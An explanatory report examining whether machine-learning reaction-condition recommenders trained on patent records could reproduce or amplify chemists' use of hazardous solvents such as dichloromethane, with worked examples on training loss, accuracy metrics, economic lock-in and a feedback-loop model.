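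Solvent use varied greatly with scale. According to the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Survey of Solvent Use*, chemists working above 100 kilograms used much less DMF, hexane and diisopropyl ether, and no diethyl ether or dioxane. Yet the blog post reports that dioxane was becoming more common in the survey as a whole, because it suits two popular reactions that use palladium catalysts.

Newer solvents had made little headway by 2012. Of those the survey tracked, only 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, a close relative of THF, showed a significant increase. *Replacement of Less-Preferred Dipolar Aprotic and Ethereal Solvents in Synthetic Organic Chemistry* compares 2019 with 2007–2012 in the same journal and finds similarly little change in the family of solvents that includes DMF. DMF, acetonitrile, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) and N-methyl-2-pyrrolidinone (NMP) remained the four most popular,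 though DMF and acetonitrile had swapped places. There were small changes among the less popular solvents. Dimethylacetamide, a relative of DMF, was not among the 25 most-used solvents of 2019, and some chemists had taken up dimethyl carbonate, a more sustainable alternative.

CAS's *Decoding 25 Years of Process Chemistry* summarises the largest and most recent count of process chemistry, which CAS, the American Chemical Society's database division, carried out with the drug company Lilly. It covered more than 34,000 reactions from 4,805 articles published in the same journal between 2000 and 2025. THF and dichloromethane remained the leading solvents, although a sizeable fraction of reactions used water. Unlike the patent collection, this sample relies partly on specialists who checked and indexed the reactions, so it should contain fewer extraction errors. Like the patent collection, however,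 it lacks full data on the final steps, because CAS has only partly indexed work-up and purification.

The CAS result shows that chemists did not abandon dichloromethane after 2016, so York's finding can't be dismissed on the grounds that the patents are too old to show such a change. But the result is a ranking, and dichloromethane could lose a third of its share and still come second. The result also doesn't show how the journal's trends compare with those in patents.

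The dioxane example also suggests that York's flat trend can hide progress. The overall hazardous share depends on which types of reaction chemists run and which solvents they choose for each. If reactions that tend to need hazardous solvents become more popular, the share can stay level even as chemists use safer solvents for every type of reaction.

Suppose that in 1976 a quarter of reactions were of a type that used hazardous solvents 80% of the time, and the rest were of a type that used them 40% of the time. The overall share would be 50%. Forty years later, chemists have cut the two rates to 60% and 20%, but the first type now makes up three-quarters of all reactions, so the overall share is still 50%. Someone who saw only the overall share could not tell whether chemists had cut hazardous solvent use within each type or changed nothing.

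The mix of reactions in drug research has changed since 1976, partly because the palladium reactions that favour dioxane hardly existed then. Dobbelaere's software sorts reactions by type, so solvent use could be compared within each type, which would test chemists' habits better than the overall share does. A model that learns to predict a solvent for a given type of reaction would also depend more on these separate rates than on the overall share.

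### From the discovery laboratory to the factory

Patents mostly record the early stages of a project. A drug company typically applies for its main patent when its chemists have made small amounts of many candidate molecules and don't yet know which one will succeed. The US collection reflects this, with a clear lean towards drug-like molecules. When Dobbelaere and colleagues compared it with 2,434 approved drugs, the core skeletons of those drugs accounted for 72.8% of the skeletons in the patented products. Part of that overlap is trivial, because a plain benzene ring counts as a skeleton and is very common.

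Scientific Update's *Medicinal Chemistry vs Process Chemistry* describes an analysis of nearly 700,000 reactions that Roche's chemists entered in their electronic notebooks over 15 years. Pre-clinical development involved about a seventh as many reactions as discovery, and later work on the manufacturing process about a tenth as many. If other companies are similar, any large collection of drug chemistry will consist mainly of discovery chemistry.

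Scientific Update reports on types of reaction, not solvents, but the choice of reaction affects the choice of solvent. Discovery chemists at Roche made heavy use of amide couplings, which chemists habitually run in dichloromethane or DMF. The wider class that includes these couplings became less important in development, while reductions rose from about 4% of reactions to between 13% and 15%. A factory's solvents would therefore differ from a discovery laboratory's even if process chemists never replaced the solvent in any individual reaction.

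Process chemists do replace harmful solvents, for example at GlaxoSmithKline's pilot plant. Dichloromethane was the plant's third most-used solvent in 1999, and Eastman et al. cite its later drop in the ranking as evidence that industry wants to move away from such solvents at scale. The plant's records are a much closer measure of environmental harm than patents are, but they cover only one company.

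The difference between discovery and manufacturing matters because they use such different volumes of solvent. *Recent Applications of Propylene Carbonate as a Solvent in Sustainable Organic Synthesis* estimates that solvents account for more than 80% of the waste from a typical pharmaceutical or chemical operation. A successful drug may need tonnes of material every year, made by a handful of reactions, while thousands of discovery reactions produce a few grams each. Changing the solvent in one manufacturing step can save a company more than all its discovery chemists use, with almost no effect on the patent count.

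The pharmaceutical industry also doesn't represent solvent use in general. It accounts for about 9% of global consumption, according to the same review. Makers of paints, adhesives and cosmetics also use solvents in large quantities, and the patent data contain little about what happens in their factories.

Patents are therefore weak evidence about manufacturing. The process chemistry papers are better evidence, but they are also biased, because companies choose which processes to publish and have good reason to pick the ones they are proud of. If even those processes still use mainly THF and dichloromethane, ordinary practice is unlikely to be much cleaner.

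York's finding is better supported as a description of what discovery chemists write down. European patents and medicinal chemistry papers, sampled by other people using other methods, also show little change in solvent use. These early choices matter later because when a molecule succeeds, a process chemist inherits the discovery chemist's recipe and, if it uses dichloromethane, has to find the time to replace it.

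## How synthesis tools choose a solvent

Most condition recommenders learn from patents, as York's warning assumes. Dobbelaere and colleagues demonstrated their program, Rxn-INSIGHT, on the open collection of US patent reactions, and several newer research models are trained on the same data. *Data-driven recommendation of agents, temperature, and equivalence ratios for organic synthesis* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a recommender called QUARC, trained on Pistachio, a commercial database of about 15 million patent reactions, about 5 million of them unique.

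ASKCOS is a partial exception. Its established condition recommender, which Gao and colleagues published in 2018, also learned from Reaxys, which covers journal articles as well as patents. Premise 2 therefore holds if "that record" means published reactions in general rather than only patents.

Premise 3 is that the tools repeat or exaggerate the patterns of solvent use in the record. Whether they do depends on how a tool turns millions of records into one suggestion. Some tools look up similar reactions and count their solvents, others use a trained statistical model, and some newer ones combine the two.

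### Looking up similar reactions

Rxn-INSIGHT imitates a chemist searching the literature. The user enters the ingredients and the product but no conditions. The program matches each atom in the ingredients to an atom in the product and lists the bonds that have formed, broken or changed. In the paracetamol reaction, a new bond joins the nitrogen atom to the acetyl group, so the reaction is an acylation, one of ten broad classes. The program then looks for a more specific name among 527 patterns. It could classify 90% of the US patent reactions and name 51%.

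Next, it filters the database for reactions with the same class and name, the same reacting groups of atoms and the same rings next to them. This may leave very few matches for an uncommon reaction, so the user can drop the ring requirement.

The program can then rank the remaining reactions by similarity. It describes each molecule with a fingerprint that records which of 166 structural features the molecule has, and joins the fingerprints of the ingredients and the product to represent the reaction. The similarity of two reactions is the number of features they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one reaction has 40 features, another has 45 and they share 34, then 51 features occur in at least one of them and the similarity is 34/51, or 0.67. This is not the probability that the same conditions will work. In one example, the closest match scored 0.906 with this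 kind of fingerprint and 0.625 with another kind.

To suggest conditions, the program counts which solvents, catalysts and other additives occur most often among the matching reactions. Dobbelaere and colleagues tried this on nine Heck reactions, which use palladium to join two carbon atoms. All nine matched the same set of about 2,000 recorded reactions, so they got the same suggestions. The top three solvents were DMF, acetonitrile and water.

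The count doesn't measure hazard or whether the ingredients will dissolve. DMF, which CHEM21 ranks as hazardous, is on the list because chemists have often used it for Heck reactions. Premise 3 is true by design for this kind of tool.

### Training a predictor

Developers train a predictor by running it on recorded reactions and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit those reactions. The trained predictor then makes suggestions without consulting individual records.

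Tu and colleagues offer two such predictors in ASKCOS. The 2018 predictor chooses a catalyst, two solvents and two other reagents in a fixed order, with each choice influencing the next. The newer one, which they call experimental, divides the job into four parts. QUARC comes from the same research group and has the same four parts, so it is probably a version of the newer predictor.

QUARC first chooses the agents, meaning everything in the flask that does not contribute atoms to the product. It selects solvents, catalysts and bases from a single list of 1,376 substances. This is a "multi-label" task, because several substances can be right at once. QUARC adds one agent at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen, until it predicts that the set is complete. It develops the ten most probable sets in parallel.

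QUARC then predicts the temperature, choosing among 10-degree intervals between −100 and 200 °C. Its last two parts predict the amount of each ingredient and of each agent. The result is close to a recipe, but QUARC gives the amount of solvent as a ratio of molecules, which a chemist has to convert into millilitres.

Two features of this design make QUARC less likely to suggest unfamiliar solvents. Sun and colleagues left out any agent that occurred fewer than 50 times in their data, so a new plant-based solvent has to appear in 50 patent reactions before QUARC can suggest it. QUARC also treats each agent as a separate entry with no chemical properties, so, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it starts with no information about which agents behave alike. A chemist would guess that 2-methyltetrahydrofuran can often replace THF because the molecules are nearly the same, but QUARC could learn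 this only from records in which chemists had used both.

### Why a predictor learns frequencies

To train a predictor, developers need a measure of how badly it fits the records. They usually use the cross-entropy loss. For one record, this is

loss = −ln(q)

where q is the probability that the predictor gave to the solvent the chemist used. If q is 1, the loss is zero. If q is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if q is 0.01, it is 4.6. Qian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Chemistry Augmented with Text Retrieval*, use the same formula for a complete set of conditions, and add up the losses for all the reactions in the training data.

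Imagine 100 recorded reactions so similar that the predictor can't tell them apart. Chemists ran 60 of them in dichloromethane, 25 in THF and 15 in ethyl acetate. The average loss is

−(0.60 ln D + 0.25 ln T + 0.15 ln E)

where D, T and E are the probabilities that the predictor gives to the three solvents. Here are four predictors it could end up as:

| Dichloromethane | THF | Ethyl acetate | Average loss |
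|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.26 |
| 15% | 25% | 60% | 1.56 |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.94 |

The last predictor, which matches the records exactly, has the lowest loss of any choice of probabilities. Suppose that training moves a tiny amount of probability from THF to dichloromethane. For each unit moved, the loss falls by 0.60/D and rises by 0.25/T. If those two numbers differ, moving probability one way or the other reduces the loss, so training can settle only where 0.60/D, 0.25/T and 0.15/E are all equal. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, they have to be 60%, 25% and 15%.

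A multi-label predictor makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each solvent, but the result is the same. For dichloromethane the loss is −(0.60 ln D + 0.40 ln(1 − D)), which is lowest when D is 0.60. Real training only approximates this, because networks never reach the minimum exactly and some developers alter the formula to give difficult records more weight.

The predictor that favours ethyl acetate has the worst loss in the table. It would have the worst loss even if ethyl acetate had worked in all 100 reactions, because the formula contains only the solvent each chemist used, with no term for hazard or for what would have happened in another solvent.

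A predictor can learn separate frequencies for different kinds of molecule, and some of what it learns this way is good chemistry. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the usual reagent for turning an ester into an alcohol could have damaged another part of the molecule, and QUARC suggested a milder one. It could learn this because chemists had chosen milder reagents for delicate molecules, which left a pattern in the records. But chemists who choose dichloromethane because there is a bottle of it on the shelf also leave a pattern, and training can't distinguish which patterns reflect good chemical reasons.

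### Reproduction and amplification

Once the predictor has learned the frequencies 60%, 25% and 15%, its developers have to decide what to show the user. If the tool picks a solvent at random according to these probabilities, it will suggest dichloromethane for about 60 of every 100 such reactions, which matches the record. If it shows only the most probable solvent, it will suggest dichloromethane for all 100. This amplifies dichloromethane's share even though the predictor has learned the frequencies perfectly. CHEM21 classes dichloromethane as hazardous, so the hazardous share rises from 60% to 100%.

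A tool can also list several options, as ASKCOS does in its table of proposed conditions, where a chemist might find ethyl acetate in third place. Such a tool amplifies the habit only to the extent that chemists use the first option listed.

Showing only the top answer can also favour safer solvents. Suppose the records for another invented type of reaction are 30% ethyl acetate, 25% dichloromethane, 25% DMF and 20% dioxane. CHEM21 classes the last three as hazardous, so 70% of the records use a hazardous solvent. But ethyl acetate is the most common single solvent, so a tool that shows only its top answer would never suggest a hazardous one.

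We therefore can't tell from York's figure of more than 60% whether tools amplify the use of hazardous solvents, because that depends on which solvent is most common for each type of reaction. *HiRes* (Sathyanarayana, Pappala and Warrier, 2026) provides a useful measure of how large that solvent's lead usually is. The study used a cleaned-up set of about 680,000 US patent reactions, with a tenth held back for testing. Guessing the most common solvent in the whole set was right for 15.6% of the test reactions, while guessing the most common one for each reaction template (the pattern of bonds that change) was right for 38.7%.

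The leading solvent for a template accounts for roughly two-fifths of its reactions on average. A tool that showed only this solvent would hide the solvents used in the other three-fifths. It would make solvent choice much more uniform, but could either raise or lower the share of hazardous solvents. Dichloromethane and THF head most rankings of solvent use. Overusing dichloromethane would raise the hazardous share, whereas overusing THF could lower it, because CHEM21 ranks THF as problematic rather than hazardous.

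Sun and colleagues observed amplification in the temperatures QUARC predicts. More than half of the reactions in their data took place between 20 and 30 °C, around room temperature, and one version of QUARC predicted this range too often. They attributed this mainly to the imbalance in the data. QUARC also tends to suggest two or three agents regardless of how many the chemist used. It may suggest common solvents too often as well, but Sun and colleagues did not publish a comparison of how often QUARC suggests each solvent with how often it occurs in the data.

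### How developers score the tools

Developers test a recommender on reactions they kept out of its training data. The usual score is top-k accuracy, the percentage of reactions for which the recorded answer is among the tool's first k suggestions. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first suggestion, and top-3 counts the first three.

In the example with 60 reactions in dichloromethane, 25 in THF and 15 in ethyl acetate, the top-1 scores would be:

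| What the tool suggests first | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always dichloromethane | 60% |
| Each solvent as often as in the records | 44.5% |
| Always ethyl acetate | 15% |

The middle score is the sum of the squares of the solvents' shares. The tool that amplifies the record scores highest, and another tool could beat it only by telling the reactions apart. The tool that always suggests ethyl acetate would score lowest even if all its suggestions worked. Making a tool favour safer solvents would therefore usually lower its top-1 accuracy. Its top-3 accuracy need not fall, because a list of three has room for all three solvents. A tool could put ethyl acetate first and still score 100%.

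The underlying problem is that a solvent missing from the records may be one that nobody tried, as Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*. Of the 16,748 examples they retrieved of one type of reaction, only 1,037 shared their ingredients and product with another example but used different conditions.

Sun and colleagues agree that exact matching underestimates how many of a tool's suggestions would work. It can reject a recipe for using 1.3 parts of an ingredient where the record has 1.4. They propose accepting any conditions that chemists have recorded for the same reaction, or giving partial credit for chemically similar ones. *Reacon* (2025) already does something like the second. It reports that its model's first three suggestions included the recorded conditions for 63.48% of reactions, and it separately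 scores suggestions in the same cluster as the recorded conditions. The cluster score helps a safer solvent only if the clustering groups it with the hazardous one it would replace. Accepting any recorded conditions would help only where someone has already tried the safer solvent and published the result.

### Combining lookup with training

Sathyanarayana and colleagues at the company Mstack AI built HiRes to give chemists a suggestion and the past reactions behind it. They train a network to place reactions on a kind of map, with chemically similar reactions close together. The most accurate version finds the 31 recorded reactions nearest to the new one and picks the solvent that is most common among them, giving closer reactions more weight. Its first suggestion matched the recorded solvent for 53.4% of the test reactions, and one of its first three matched for 76.3%.

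| Method | Top-1 accuracy for solvents |
|---|---|
| Most common solvent overall | 15.6% |
| Most common solvent for the reaction template | 38.7% |
| Vote of nearest reactions, using a standard fingerprint | 44.3% |
| Gao and colleagues' 2018 model | 50.2% |
| HiRes | 53.4% |

HiRes clearly beats a simple popularity count but scores only about three points higher than a design that was eight years old. Its lead may be small partly because chemists' choices vary for reasons missing from the records, which would limit any model's score.

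The vote also makes HiRes easy to interpret. If 20 of 31 equally close reactions used dichloromethane, it gets 65% of the vote and becomes the first suggestion. As with Rxn-INSIGHT, the suggestion comes from counting past choices, but the trained map is a better way to find the relevant ones.

An earlier hybrid, Qian and colleagues' TextReact, retrieves text instead of structured records. It searches 2.9 million paragraphs from US patents for the three that seem most relevant to the new reaction, then feeds them to a predictor along with the molecules. Its top suggestion matched the complete recorded conditions for 88.4% of reactions, compared with 30.0% for a similar network without the text. Qian and colleagues give no separate figure for solvents.

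Accuracy rose from 30% to 88% mostly because the paragraphs being searched included the descriptions of the test reactions themselves. The search ranked the right description first about 71% of the time. When Qian and colleagues removed those descriptions, accuracy fell to 47.2%.

They also ran a harder test, training on patents from before 2015 and testing on those from 2016. With only the older paragraphs to search, TextReact hardly did better than the network without text, which fell to 18.7%. A basic lookup of the most similar reaction did even worse, falling from 27.2% when old and new patents were mixed to 7.8% on the new ones.

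Qian and colleagues explain that reactions in the same patent are often similar, so predicting one is easier for a model that has already trained on others. A company may make fifty related molecules in one patent and use the same solvent each time. If developers divide those fifty reactions at random between training and testing, the model can score well by recognising the company's standard recipe. High accuracy on such a test is therefore much weaker evidence that a tool can work out which solvent a new reaction needs than that it closely repeats past choices.

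### Popularity or chemistry?

Beker and colleagues made the best-known case that these models learn little except what is popular. They chose the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that uses palladium to join two carbon atoms, because chemists have published thousands of examples. They excluded patents and used reactions from journals, where the data are cleaner. They grouped the solvents into six classes and trained several kinds of neural network to predict the solvent class and the base, another ingredient the reaction needs. They then compared the networks' predictions with always guessing the most popular solvent class and base.

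| Prediction | Popularity | Best simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Base, first guess | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Solvent class, first guess | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Solvent class, first three guesses | 75.5% | 81.2% |

They concluded that the networks did not do significantly better than guessing by popularity. That is fair for bases, and for solvents when three guesses were allowed, but it understates the results for the first guess at the solvent. There the best network was right about half the time, and guessing by popularity less than a third. This gap is much larger than the variation in the network's score between test runs, which was about eight points. More elaborate networks, which take in the structure of the molecules directly, stayed below 50%.

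Beker and colleagues suspect that the literature doesn't contain the missing information. Chemists have favourite recipes and use what they have in stock, and they rarely publish failures. A description of the molecules wouldn't let a model predict which solvent a chemist had available.

Sun and colleagues replied to this paper with a tougher comparison. Beker and colleagues had used one set of popular conditions for all their couplings. Sun and colleagues looked up the most popular conditions for each of more than 1,500 narrow reaction classes. They also kept all reactions from any one patent document together in either the training set or the test set. QUARC still did better overall than the popular conditions, though Sun and colleagues call the improvement modest.

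The advantage depended on the type of reaction. QUARC helped most with reactions that attach a nitrogen atom to a ring, which are sensitive to their conditions and often need a lot of adjustment. Popularity did better for reductions and for removing protecting groups, the temporary caps that chemists put on reactive parts of a molecule. A few standard recipes work for almost all of these reactions, so looking closely at the molecule adds little.

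This dispute matters to chemists who want recipes that work, but it matters less for York's warning, because both teams measured agreement with the records. Even if Sun and colleagues are right that a recommender adjusts its choice to the molecule, rather than just suggesting popular solvents as Beker and colleagues argue, it has no information about safer solvents that chemists could have used but didn't.

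The records don't have to come from patents. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models on the electronic notebooks of the drug company AstraZeneca, for a palladium reaction that joins nitrogen to a ring. The models' top three suggestions included the recorded conditions about 90% of the time. But the chemists' choice of conditions had changed over the years, so Genheden and colleagues advise retraining the models periodically. A tool retrained on the notebooks of chemists who had given up dichloromethane might therefore seldom suggest it.

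### Tests of what the tools suggest

None of these tests measured hazard. A wrong prediction that replaces benzene with ethyl acetate lowers top-k accuracy as much as one that replaces ethyl acetate with benzene, which is more hazardous.

The same is true of tests on general-purpose language models, which chemists can ask for a solvent. *From What to Why* (2025), which presents a system of cooperating AI agents for choosing conditions, compares several such models by top-1 accuracy. The case for premise 3 is weaker for these models, because their training text presumably includes textbooks and solvent guides as well as recipes. Top-1 accuracy can't show whether they recommend dichloromethane more or less often than it appears in patents, or whether their answer changes if the chemist asks for a safe solvent.

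*From Feasible to Practical* (2026), a paper on choosing between synthetic routes, comes closest to a hazard test. It gives each agent that QUARC suggests for a step a toxicity penalty from 0 to 1. The penalties for solvents come from Prat and colleagues' guide where possible, and those for catalysts come from a separate study. These sources covered only about 150 of QUARC's agents. The language model GPT-4o scored the other 1,200 or so, which makes their penalties less certain, though common solvents are the most likely to be in a published guide.

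*From Feasible to Practical* uses these costs to compare routes. Testing premise 3 would instead require comparing QUARC's suggestions with the records. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for any recommender, though it wouldn't be difficult. Sun and colleagues have released QUARC's code and trained models, and the US patent reactions are free to download. A researcher could run QUARC on several thousand reactions it had not trained on, sort its first-choice solvents into CHEM21's tiers, and compare the share that are hazardous with the share among the solvents the chemists used, ideally within each reaction type.

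## When copying the past becomes lock-in

The University of York warns that AI tools could compound decades of unsustainable solvent use. For that to happen, chemists have to follow the tools' suggestions (premise 4) and the results have to train later tools (premise 5). A tool that favours hazardous solvents does little harm if chemists ignore it. Even if they follow it, the harm may fade as safer experiments enter the data that train the next version. It also matters whether the tools suggest hazardous solvents as often as they appear in past experiments or more often.

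### What economists mean by lock-in

The term "lock-in" comes from economics. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can commit everyone to one technology, even if it isn't the better one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to make people switch.

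Arthur (1983) had earlier illustrated the idea in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and can drive on either side of the road. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, could put one side ahead. Drivers are then better off joining the majority, and soon everybody drives on that side. After that, a small reward for switching sides would probably persuade nobody.

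Puffert's *Path Dependence* sets out Arthur's model with numbers. Some people prefer technique A and others prefer B. Each person's preferred technique is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8, but the value of either technique rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so B gets no new adopters.

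In another version everyone has the same tastes. A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19. B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters, but nobody had a reason to choose it first.

Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on past events as well as present conditions. Lock-in occurs when such a process settles on an outcome that people can't easily leave. Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, largely because the engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways of that width. Engineers have mostly favoured a wider spacing, but a new line has to connect to the existing ones.

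A habit can also persist for more ordinary reasons. A company may keep an obsolete machine until it wears out, which delays change but doesn't prevent it. Or the habit may still be the best choice. Puffert recounts that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued this about the QWERTY keyboard. They cited studies in which the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most 2% to 6% more efficient, too little to repay the cost of retraining typists. More generally, they doubted that an inferior outcome would last if people could foresee a better one and profit from achieving it.

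York's flat trend fits any of these explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing which solvent chemists would choose if past use did not influence them. If they would still choose dichloromethane, they are not locked in, but if they would choose something safer and are slowly switching to it, they are only delayed by past use.

Arthur's mechanism partly applies to solvents. A popular solvent has more published recipes, which make the next chemist's work easier, although dichloromethane doesn't dissolve anything better because other chemists use it. Condition recommenders such as QUARC strengthen this advantage by leaving out rare solvents. The problem can arise even with planned experiments. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, based on 66,000 of them, explains that chemists have to include new reagents deliberately until there are enough results for the recommendation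 tool to use them.

Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for lock-in is for the owner of a better product to sell it below cost until it catches on, then raise the price. This remedy is weaker for solvents than for keyboards because nobody owns ethyl acetate, so no supplier could expect to recover the loss. A drug company could still gain by coordinating a switch among its own chemists, since it pays for their solvents and their waste.

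### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model with invented numbers shows the difference between delay and lock-in. In it, 65% of recorded reactions use a hazardous solvent, but chemists choosing for themselves would now use one in only 30%. Developers retrain the tool at intervals, and new reactions make up a tenth of its data each time.

If the tool suggests hazardous solvents exactly as often as they occur in the record, the hazardous share after one update is

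new h = (1 − w)h + w(ah + (1 − a)c)

where h is the hazardous share of the record, c is the share chemists would choose unaided, a is the fraction of new reactions that follow the tool, and w is the weight of the new reactions.

If chemists follow the tool half the time, half of the new reactions are 65% hazardous and the other half 30%, which averages 47.5%. These reactions are a tenth of the data, so the record falls only from 65% to 63.25%. Subtracting c from both sides of the formula shows what happens in later rounds:

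new gap = old gap × (1 − w(1 − a))

The gap, h − c, starts at 35 percentage points. With no uptake, it shrinks by 10% a round and halves in about 7 rounds. With 50% uptake, it shrinks by 5% a round and halves in about 14. The record ends up at 30% in both cases, so copying alone delays the change and would prevent it only if chemists followed the tool every time.

The result is different if the tool always suggests the class of solvent that is most common in the record. Hazardous solvents start at 65% of the record, so the tool suggests them. With 50% uptake, half of new reactions follow the tool and use hazardous solvents, as do 30% of the other half. That makes 65% of all new reactions, so the hazardous share of the record never changes. This is lock-in, because chemists choosing for themselves would use hazardous solvents in only 30% of reactions.

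| Reactions that follow the tool | Rounds to close half the gap, proportional tool | Final hazardous share, proportional tool | Final hazardous share, majority tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 8 | 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 14 | 30% | 65% |
| 80% | 34 | 30% | 86% |

The majority tool can keep hazardous solvents in the majority only if a + (1 − a)c is above 0.5, which here requires uptake above about 29%. At 20% uptake, the hazardous share drops below half after 12 rounds. The tool then starts suggesting safer solvents, which pushes the hazardous share below what chemists would have chosen unaided. At 80% uptake, the hazardous share rises, which is the compounding that York warns about.

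The threshold depends heavily on which solvents chemists would choose unaided. About 9% uptake would be enough to keep hazardous solvents in the majority if chemists would otherwise use them in 45% of reactions, but it would take about 44% uptake if they would otherwise use them in only 10%.

The result also depends on the starting point. With 50% uptake, a record that began at 45% hazardous would fall to 15%, because the tool would suggest safer solvents from the outset. With the same chemists and tool, the hazardous share would end up at 65% or 15% depending only on history, which is path dependence in Arthur's sense. With the proportional tool, it ends up at 30% from any starting point.

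Persuading chemists isn't always enough to break this lock-in. At 50% uptake, even if every chemist who ignores the majority tool gave up hazardous solvents altogether, the hazardous share of the record would approach 50% but never fall below it, so the tool would keep suggesting hazardous solvents.

The model also complicates premise 5. If developers never retrained the proportional tool, it would keep suggesting hazardous solvents 65% of the time, and with 50% uptake 47.5% of new reactions would use them indefinitely. Retraining lets that figure fall towards 30%. So the feedback loop helps when a tool merely copies, and the worst case is a tool that everyone uses and nobody updates. Old models do still get used, as when Tu and colleagues demonstrate ASKCOS's interactive planner with a route-finding model from 2016.

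Even regular retraining may work slowly. Patents from 2016 make up about 5% of the US collection, so adding a year of patents to all the earlier ones would give a w of about 0.05. With one update a year, closing half the gap would take about 14 years with no uptake and 27 with 50% uptake. A developer could speed this up by giving recent reactions more weight.

Real tools choose among many solvents, not two classes, and choose separately for each type of reaction. A tool that shows only its top answer could therefore lock one type of reaction into dichloromethane and another into ethyl acetate. Still, the distinction between copying and exaggerating holds more generally. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows mathematically that a model can remain stable however many times its output returns to the training data, if it draws its predictions in proportion to what it has learned. A model that always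 gives its top prediction has no such guarantee. Fresh examples from people also stabilise the system, much as chemists who ignore the tool do here.

### How often chemists follow the tools

No published figure appears to exist for how often chemists accept a tool's choice of solvent. The best evidence on uptake is about routes and comes from the drug company AstraZeneca. *AiZynth impact on medicinal chemistry practice at AstraZeneca* (Shields, Howells and colleagues, 2024) describes three years' use of the company's planning software. The software automatically proposes routes to every molecule the company's chemists design, more than 5,000 a month. Regular use by chemists is much less common. About 30 chemists routinely use the tool that plans one step at a time, and roughly three times as many regularly use the automatic planner.

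Shields and colleagues describe seven projects in which the software helped, and in most of them the chemists changed what it had proposed. For one molecule, it suggested combining three ingredients in a single step, which the chemists split into two to reduce side reactions. Shields and colleagues say that experienced users "seek inspiration from AiZynth rather than perfection".

In another project, software suggested a reaction and chemists chose the solvent through experiments. The software proposed replacing an acid group with bromine, a reaction it had learned from 19 precedents. The reaction worked when the chemists first ran it in DMF, but the product evaporated while they were isolating it. They switched to iodine and optimised the conditions, reaching a 92% yield in a mixture of acetic acid and water.

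These cases can't give a value for a, because Shields and colleagues chose successes and don't report what share of proposals chemists followed. The software they describe also doesn't recommend solvents. Chemists may follow solvent suggestions more often than route suggestions, since a bad route can waste weeks, while a familiar solvent usually works well enough that nobody has a reason to question it.

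Other evidence shows that chemists use and value these tools, but not how often they follow their suggestions. Tu and colleagues say that ASKCOS has assisted hundreds of chemists in their daily work. In *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (2024), industrial chemists preferred a new model's proposals to the recorded reactions it had learned from. Cursor's *Elsevier reports* describes a survey of 3,200 researchers in all fields, in which 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier. Most respondents mainly used it to find recent research, which for a chemist could include looking up a recipe.

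Chemists follow nearly all of the software's suggestions when doing so is part of the procedure. *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis* (2025) describes a "suggestion & feedback loop" in which chemists carry out the experiments that the language model Chemma suggests. Such a loop need not preserve old habits, because the measured results can count against a popular solvent that performs badly. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the companies' near-autonomous project produced a new process, and that most of the molecules it makes were missing from two large commercial catalogues. But a search for high yields will favour a safer solvent only if that solvent also happens to give a high yield.

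Developers usually ask for more caution than this. Sathyanarayana and colleagues want qualified chemists to check HiRes's suggestions, and want whoever deploys it to filter out hazardous reactions first. Either check might miss a routine reaction in dichloromethane. We can't tell from the evidence whether uptake for solvents is above or below 29%, the level at which lock-in becomes possible in the model.

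### Habits that predate the tools

In practice, the past influences chemists' unaided choices, although the model treats them as free of it. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues tested whether popular ingredients are popular because they work. They studied metal oxide crystals that chemists grow in hot water with the help of amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. A public database held 5,010 of these crystal structures, made with 415 amines. Of those amines, 70 (17%) accounted for 79% of the structures.

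The team then tested 27 popular amines and 28 that other chemists had used rarely or never. Prices didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The team ran about ten experiments with each amine, choosing the acidity and amounts at random within sensible limits. At least one experiment gave a good crystal for 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the popular amines worked better.

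Jia and colleagues also trained one set of models on 467 reactions that students had chosen and another on 370 random ones. In 110 new experiments, the best model trained on the students' data predicted the outcome correctly 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best one trained on the random data. Their predictions differed for 23 experiments. The model trained on the students' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. The test somewhat favoured the model trained on random data, because the new experiments were random too, but the students' habits had still led to a model that ruled out conditions that worked.

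Two of the researchers, Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, later wrote in Springer Nature Communities' *Rolling the dice again* that chemists, themselves included, are "creatures of habit". They had since begun to explore new systems with randomised experiments and to use robots to run more of them.

Evidence about growing crystals may not apply to solvents, and a popular choice can be a good one. Jia and colleagues mention polyethylene glycol, an additive for growing protein crystals, which appears in 36% of database entries but succeeds 59% of the time, so researchers arguably use it too little. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes using familiar conditions as a rational way for chemists to make success likely. That is true for each chemist, but the same kind of individually rational choice leads Arthur's adopters to the worse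 technology.

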